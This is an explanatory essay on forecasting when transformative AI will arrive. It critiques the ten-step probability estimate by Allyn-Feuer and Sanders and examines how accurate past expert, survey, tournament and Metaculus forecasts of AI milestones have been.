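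Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost certain to produce low odds, and that a sceptical reader should therefore ask whether theirs is fair. When an event that is sure to happen is split into ten steps, a forecaster who is too cautious to give any step more than 95% will give the event no more than about 60%. Listing routes to success has the opposite effect. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works.

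### Does success at one step make the next more likely?

The formula works only if each probability takes full account of the earlier successes, and people find that hard to do. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, or slow, with a 10% chance at each. Someone who doesn't know which it is and ignores the earlier successes would give every step 50%, and multiplying those figures gives 0.1%. The true chance of ten successes is 17%, nearly all of it from the fast case.

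In this example, a careful forecaster would give 50% for the first step, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for each of the others. Success at the first step is strong evidence that the forecaster is in the fast world, which makes the later steps much more likely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied to this objection in advance. They said some of their figures would have been quite different without the assumption of earlier success. In a world on the way to transformative AGI, they expected much cheaper chips and much faster construction of chip factories and power plants than otherwise. They also expected less risk from natural pandemics but more from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, so conditioning doesn't always raise the product.

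Even so, 46% for chips and power looks low. The estimate assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, so AI can already do human work for less than $25 an hour, good robots are cheap, and building more chips would be very profitable. The best defence of the figure is that the earlier steps may succeed too late. If they succeed only in 2041, two years are not enough to build the factories, however much money investors offer. But if they succeed in 2033, a decade remains, and 46% seems too pessimistic.

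### Can strength in one place make up for weakness in another?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed criticism. He argued that strong progress on one item in the list can make up for weak progress on another, though the list treats them as separate requirements. Very efficient algorithms would make AI cheap to run even on mediocre chips, and would reduce the number of chips needed. Very cheap chips would make up for inefficient algorithms.

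He compared the method to a mistake about sums. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below their averages, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if the quantities follow bell curves, the chance that their total is above its average is 50%. When only the total matters, requiring every quantity to be above average gives a far lower probability.

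Christiano also suspected that most of what AI could do in 2023 would have been possible with the methods of 2013, given much more computing power and some adjustment. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, imagined a physically impossible computer that could do 10^50 calculations a second. He gave an 80% chance that 2023 methods would produce AGI on it, and a 50% chance that 2013 methods would. If that is right, whether the algorithms for AGI exist depends on how much computing power they can use. Sanders answered that his 60% referred to algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. He thought a higher figure would be completely reasonable, but couldn't justify one near 100%.

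Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had kept the steps generic to avoid excluding other routes. Their one firm assumption, which is hard to dispute, was that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on electrically powered semiconductor chips from expensive factories. Their estimate of running costs also allowed for AI much more efficient than the brain, as Christiano acknowledged after first overlooking it. The objection about compensation is therefore weaker for the running-cost step than for the list as a whole. It still applies to learning speed, because an AI that learned more slowly than a person could be worth having if one copy's training served a million others.

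Another problem is that the derailment figures can only lower the estimate. Christiano asked whether the 70% for war meant that a war would make AGI impossible. Sanders said it did not, and that AGI could still arrive by 2043 if some things went wrong. That makes the figure an adjustment for one possible source of delay. Christiano replied that a fair list would also include adjustments for things that could bring AGI forward. Fear of a war might, for instance, lead governments to pay for chip factories. He agreed that disruptions usually slow technology down, so these additions might not raise the estimate by much.

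### Running costs, chips and robots since 2023

The 16% for running cost is the lowest figure in the list, and it depends heavily on how much computation human-level work requires. Christiano reads the paper as starting from the brain and equating each firing of a synapse (a connection between two nerve cells) with one to ten million calculations. By that measure, GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, should have had roughly the abilities of a brain with a thousand neurons, which is fewer than a jellyfish has, but it could write essays. Computer vision also matched people on many tests with millions of times less computation than this comparison implies. Both examples suggest that AI can do at least some human work with far less computing power than the brain seems to use.

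More recent figures also show that the cost condition is easy to meet for the computer-based tasks that today's systems can do. Chan and colleagues estimate that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. A person paid $25 an hour would earn $200 for eight hours, so the AI would be cheaper as long as a million tokens cost less than $400. AI companies usually charge much less than that.

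This is a good reason to raise the 16%, and raising it to 60% would make the final estimate 1.5%, as in the table above. But it doesn't settle whether the condition will be met, because the condition covers nearly all work. A system that could replace a surgeon or a senior researcher might need much more computation per hour than current models, and one that controlled a robot would have to process video all day.

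Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's computers could run 20 million AI researchers. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so matching all of them would require about 175 times as much capacity. If capacity doubled every year, this would take seven or eight years. More efficient software would shorten that time, while robots and more demanding models would lengthen it. The supply of electricity and sites could also fall behind, partly because of local opposition to data centres. The chip condition looks achievable by 2043, but only if investment keeps growing quickly for most of the period.

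Robots are harder to judge from progress in software. Sanders offered a test that doesn't depend on AI. Many people around the world would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hire them to do so. If robots lacked only intelligence, remote operators could supply it, so the robot bodies must be too expensive or not good enough. The argument isn't conclusive, because slow connections and poor controls would also discourage employers, but it is decent evidence that better AI alone would not have automated physical work in 2023.

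AI researchers were about as optimistic about robots as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave AI a 50% chance of being able to wire a new house by 2040, and extending a straight line to 2043 gives about 59%, close to the paper's 60% for robots. However, wiring a house is only one task, and the paper also requires cheap robots in large numbers.

### What the contest's judges decided

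Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest attracted 135 submissions. Open Philanthropy awarded a total of $225,000 to six individuals or teams, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were not among them.

Their loss is weak evidence against the 0.4% estimate. The contest had a second question, about the risk from AGI, and the judges were looking for the best challenges to their own opinions rather than the most accurate number. Schukraft explained in a comment on the announcement that other staff might have picked different winners and that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views very much. The winners were also more sceptical about AI risk than the judges, so a sceptical conclusion did not prevent an essay from winning.

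### Why the survey figure is so much higher

HLMI is a harder target than transformative AGI in some ways, because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while transformative AGI only has to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost. But the big difference is scale, since HLMI arrives when machines can do the work, even if nobody has built enough chips or robots to replace the workforce. ESPAI respondents also have to assume that science continues without major disruption, which rules out at least some of the wars, pandemics and depressions in the paper's list.

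Without its conditions for chips and derailments, the paper's estimate rises to 2.3%. Dropping the robot condition as well raises it to 3.8%, which is generous because HLMI includes physical work. The survey's 42% is still 11 times higher. Reaching 42% with only the three remaining conditions (algorithms, learning speed and running cost) would require probabilities averaging about 75%, instead of the paper's 60%, 40% and 16%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how efficiently AI can learn and run.

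The paper's estimate is much less unusual when compared with the answers on full automation of labor (FAOL). Among the 2023 respondents who gave a probability of FAOL by 2043, the median was 2%, so at least half were within a few percentage points of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, even though FAOL doesn't require mass production either.

The two methods also treat AI-driven research differently. A survey respondent who expects AI to speed up its own development can give a higher number. The paper has no separate step for this, though AI-driven research would make several of its conditions easier to meet by helping engineers develop better algorithms, chips and robots. Christiano considered it one of the most important factors in any forecast of AGI. He argued that if physical work is the hardest part, AI will probably automate research first and then use that research to solve the physical problems.

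Sanders agreed that AI able to do AI research more cheaply than people could speed up progress enormously, depending on its value relative to its cost. But AI could help with research long before it met the paper's cost condition. A system that costs $100 an hour is four times too expensive to count as transformative AGI, yet it would be a bargain for a company that pays its researchers $300 an hour. People still disagree about whether such help can sustain an acceleration, but anyone who thinks it can should raise several of the ten probabilities together, which increases the product much more than raising any one of them.

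## How accurate have such forecasts been so far?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at language, programming and mathematics, but their predicted dates for AI to master some games and physical tasks were too early. AI specialists have done better than superforecasters on questions about AI benchmarks, though both groups gave low probabilities to the scores that AI systems later reached. Nobody can score the surveys' forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because they are all conditional on machines that do not exist yet.

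### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each prediction to a single date and calculated how many years ahead that date was when the prediction was made. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their timescales followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

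They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data gave the theory little support.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, where "expert authority" meant roughly that someone relied on an expert's intuition and gave no further reasons. I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about his coding. He added that Grace could find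 the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them, and this time the groups differed. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% predicted it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The last figure comes from only six people. These differences don't show that any group is more accurate, since none of the dates had arrived. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose a career working on it.

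AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate problem with the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1990, 2000 and 2010, a third of forecasters predicted AI in ten years, a third in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2012, the ten-year and twenty-year predictions from 1990 and the ten-year predictions from 2000 have failed. People forecast in the same way each time, but the failed predictions average about 13 years and the whole set averages 20, because short predictions fail sooner. A match between failed predictions and all predictions is therefore not evidence that people keep making the same mistake.

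AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. If the older methods were bad, this is some evidence against the newer ones. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than the rest, but they were public statements. Donald Michie's survey from the early 1970s had a median of fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. People who announce a date in public seem to choose earlier dates than people who answer a questionnaire, by about a decade in AI Impacts' rough comparison. The famous failures of early AI researchers are therefore a poor guide to how accurate surveys will be.

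### How the ESPAI tasks turned out

ESPAI is a better test because it asked about specific tasks, some of which researchers expected within a few years. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander, with the help of judges, recorded which of the 32 tasks from the 2016 and 2022 surveys AI had done. The table shows ten of the tasks. The 2016 dates are aggregate forecasts from Grace and colleagues, and the 2022 dates and the outcomes are from Alexander.

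| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | Done in 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2025 | Done in 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Done in 2022 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | Done in 2022 |
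| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | Done in 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | Not done |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | Not done |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | 2025 | Not done |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | 2032 | Not done |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | Not done |

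"Not done" means not done as of June 2023, and AI may have done some of these tasks since. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave each of the ten at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033.

Alexander thought the 2016 respondents had done remarkably well, with six tasks forecast too early and six too late. He was especially impressed that they had expected AI to manage the history essay in 2023, exactly when he thought it did. But he used the median answer. The averaged curve that Grace and colleagues published reaches 50% in 2026, which would make the forecast three years too late.

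Counting early and late tasks also gives a distorted picture when many dates are still in the future. In June 2023, a task forecast for 2026 could already have been done early, but it couldn't yet be late. It is fairer to look only at tasks whose dates had passed. Respondents in 2016 gave nine of the tasks on Alexander's list a date before 2023, and AI had done four of them. If the forecasts were good, AI should have done somewhat more than half, so the respondents look slightly too optimistic about the tasks they expected soonest. They were too pessimistic about others. By the end of 2022, AI had done six tasks they expected in 2026.

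The overdue tasks were three kinds of video game, folding laundry and phone banking. Most of the tasks achieved early involved writing code, answering questions or explaining things, which language models learned to do together. Respondents in 2016 could not have known that one type of system would manage so many different tasks. Their forecasts look accurate on average partly because the two kinds of error cancel out.

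The 2022 respondents did worse. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI did earlier than they expected and none that it did later. The lack of late tasks means little, because the earliest date they gave for any task was 2024. Eight of the nine early tasks fell outside their 90% range, which is more telling because it means they had thought it very unlikely that AI would do these tasks so soon.

AI had already done some of the tasks before the survey. Pluribus, a poker program, beat professional players in 2019, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet the 2022 respondents forecast 2027. Perhaps they assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which the judges ruled that ChatGPT met when it came out, about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those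 five ranged from four to ten years, much like the forecasts for other tasks.

Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something of medium difficulty, and give the same number whenever someone asks. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas the dates wouldn't have moved at all if people had kept to their earlier forecasts. The date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. This can't fully explain the HLMI forecasts, though, because the predicted time remaining more than halved between the 2022 and 2024 surveys.

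The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would do first. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The figure is uncertain because it is based on less than a year of results, but it is a reason to doubt the predicted order as well as the dates.

### Did AI really do the task?

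Several of these outcomes depend on how one reads the question. The game task, for instance, requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman". An explanation that sounded good could pass that test even if the program had made its move for another reason.

Alexander is also inconsistent about two tasks. His table for the 2016 survey lists AI as able to transcribe speech in a variety of accents by 2022 and to turn a video into a 3D model of the scene by 2021, but his table for the 2022 survey lists neither as achieved. Without them, the number of tasks that arrived well before the dates forecast in 2016 falls from six to four. His summary of the laundry task requires folding "as well as the best humans", but the questionnaire required only the standard of a typical clothing-store employee. A judge who used the summary could have marked the task as not achieved after a robot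 had already met the questionnaire's standard.

ESPAI also asks when a task will be feasible, not when AI will do it, and nobody can observe feasibility directly. Few companies have a reason to build a champion Angry Birds player, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. Once AI does a task, we know it is feasible, but a task that AI hasn't done may have been feasible for years. Scores like Alexander's therefore make forecasters look more over-optimistic than they were.

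### Papers, theorems and open problems

Forecasts are hardest to score for the tasks most closely related to an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues added the task of producing a machine-learning paper to their survey in 2023, and respondents gave it an even chance of being feasible by 2042. The AI-generated paper that passed peer review for a workshop comes close, but the task requires a paper that the main conference could accept.

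The question sets no minimum success rate. If one good paper in a hundred attempts is enough, AI may meet the condition long before anyone would trust it with a research project. The debugging failures that Chan and colleagues report for GPT-6 are therefore evidence against reliable automated research, but not against AI producing a single acceptable paper.

The theorem task is stricter than the open-problem task, which requires only one solution found without human help. AI has to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and come up with the theorems as well, so a single theorem, however important, would not be enough. The 2016 forecast for the theorem task was 2059, and the 2023 forecast was 2045.

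A company's claim to have met either condition is unverified until other mathematicians check the proof. A proof-checking program can help, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. People still have to confirm that the statement matches the famous problem. They also have to find out how much help the AI had, which may be the hardest part to settle from outside the company.

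Competition mathematics is easier to score because the problems have known solutions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This makes the 2016 forecast of 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam look decades too late. The comparison is inexact because the Putnam is for university students and an Olympiad gold medal doesn't require beating the best contestants.

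### Experts and superforecasters on benchmarks

The Olympiad was also the subject of a question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the paper on the results. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual outcomes.

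| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Even a good forecaster can give the actual result a low probability. If a score could fall into any of ten equally likely ranges, a perfect forecaster would give each range 10%. But AI did better than both groups expected every time, which does count against them, though the specialists gave the outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results are not fully independent tests, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them.

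Specialists were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. One reason may be that specialists also expected more progress in climate technology than actually occurred. For 2024, the median climate specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. If specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, their forecasts will be more accurate in fast-moving fields than in slow ones, and their better results on AI could owe as much to optimism as to knowledge.

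The Forecasting Research Institute also compared individual forecasters with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and one extending the current trend. On average, neither superforecasters nor specialists beat these rules. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which such rules tend to predict well, so the rules might do less well on questions about AI alone.

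Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had found the same underestimation earlier. In 2021 he paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI scores for June of each of the next four years. For June 2022 they expected about 13% on MATH, and the actual score was 50%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) covers the second year, for which he made his own forecasts in advance. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within the range he expected. He ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI specialists, its superforecasters and then Hypermind.

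The tournament asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants against Metaculus's newer forecast instead of the real scores. Later results support his ranking of the two tournament groups. Specialists may have done better than superforecasters partly because they heard in time about Minerva, a Google system that raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in July 2022, while people were making their initial forecasts. At that stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the score would be above 55% in 2024.

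*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes machine-learning researchers as having improved between the first and second years, but the evidence for that is thin. Steinhardt's low opinion of experts in the first year came from informal hallway conversations, whereas in the second year he looked at formal forecasts with some money at stake. The experts may have improved, or they may just think harder when their forecasts are scored.

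### The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast

More recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, LEAP's panellists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

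The jump is less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader commented under the post that this set had only 15 hard problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. With so few problems, a score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

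That doesn't make the forecast correct, because it was about the score, not the underlying success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute says the final result for 2026 will be at least 33% even if models do worse on later sets. But because the score can differ from the success rate, the five-year error is a poor measure of how much the experts underestimated AI's programming ability. The experts also disagreed a good deal with the most optimistic panellists. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

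### How Metaculus changed its mind

Metaculus did well on Steinhardt's benchmarks, but its dates for general AI have been much less steady. Alexander followed a question about when a fairly modest kind of general AI would arrive, one that can pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and hold a convincing conversation. The forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Forecasters then moved the date about 15 years later for no obvious reason, before it dropped sharply around April 2022. If their mid-2023 date was right, the date they gave three years earlier was 25 years too late.

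Changing a forecast is sensible when there is news. The forecast date moved earlier in 2022 after a Google paper about a language model called PaLM, but the release of ChatGPT hardly moved it. Some forecasters said the PaLM paper had removed their doubts about whether larger models would keep getting better. One wrote that progress no longer required theoretical breakthroughs, and other users replied that the crowd should have seen this years before. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, the forecasters who changed their minds had decided that progress now depended on "grind", meaning money and hard work, rather than "insight". People can predict grind fairly well, as when a company estimates how long a video game will take to make, but nobody knows when a new idea will come.

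Metaculus has a longer record on yes-or-no questions. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared 1,373 of its forecasts with a simple formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. Alexander describes the improvement on AI as about half as big, although 0.88 is 70% of 1.25. Either way, the forecasts were useful, but less so for AI than for other subjects. This may be because AI is harder to predict or because Metaculus asked harder questions about it.

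### From benchmarks to an intelligence explosion

The record gives some support to the view that AI will reach human level sooner than researchers expect, but benchmarks are an unusual kind of task. They have clear answers, so companies can train their models on similar problems and see at once whether the models improve. Most jobs involve work that nobody can mark so quickly. Economic effects are even further removed from benchmark scores, since most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect of AI on productivity or employment. Forecasters who badly underestimated MATH scores could therefore still be right about AI's progress on most jobs and its effects on the economy.

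The HLMI forecast is especially hard to judge from the average accuracy of task forecasts, because HLMI requires AI to do every task. Suppose AI learns 99 out of 100 tasks five years earlier than forecast and the slowest one ten years later than forecast. The typical task forecast would be too late, but the HLMI forecast would be ten years too early. The overdue tasks in the 2016 survey therefore matter more for HLMI than their small number suggests, at least if they were overdue because they are hard and not because nobody tried them.

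Programming and mathematics may matter more for an intelligence explosion because they make up much of AI research, and AI has usually progressed faster in them than forecasters expected. If AI can take over most research before it can fold laundry well, past forecasting errors suggest it could do so earlier than the surveys imply.

Some long-range forecasts can now be partly checked. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. The 2016 ESPAI respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and it did not arrive. That outcome fits their forecast, but it fits a forecast of 1% almost equally well. It counts more clearly against a forecast of 50%, since the respondents gave a 90% chance to what happened and that forecast would have given it only 50%.

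A good short-term record doesn't show whom to trust on long-term questions either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about the risks humanity faces by 2100. Armstrong and Sotala had given a reason to expect this. Experts tend to predict well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion have never had this feedback, whereas benchmark forecasters get it every year.

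The available record also helps in judging only when HLMI will arrive, not how likely explosive progress is afterwards. That likelihood depends on how fast research speeds up once machines can do all of it, which can't be inferred from results for poker, essays or programming tests. If past errors persuaded someone to raise the chance of HLMI by 2043 from 42% to 60%, and they left the chance of explosive progress after HLMI unchanged, the chance that HLMI arrives by 2043 and explosive progress follows within two years would rise from about 8% to 12%.
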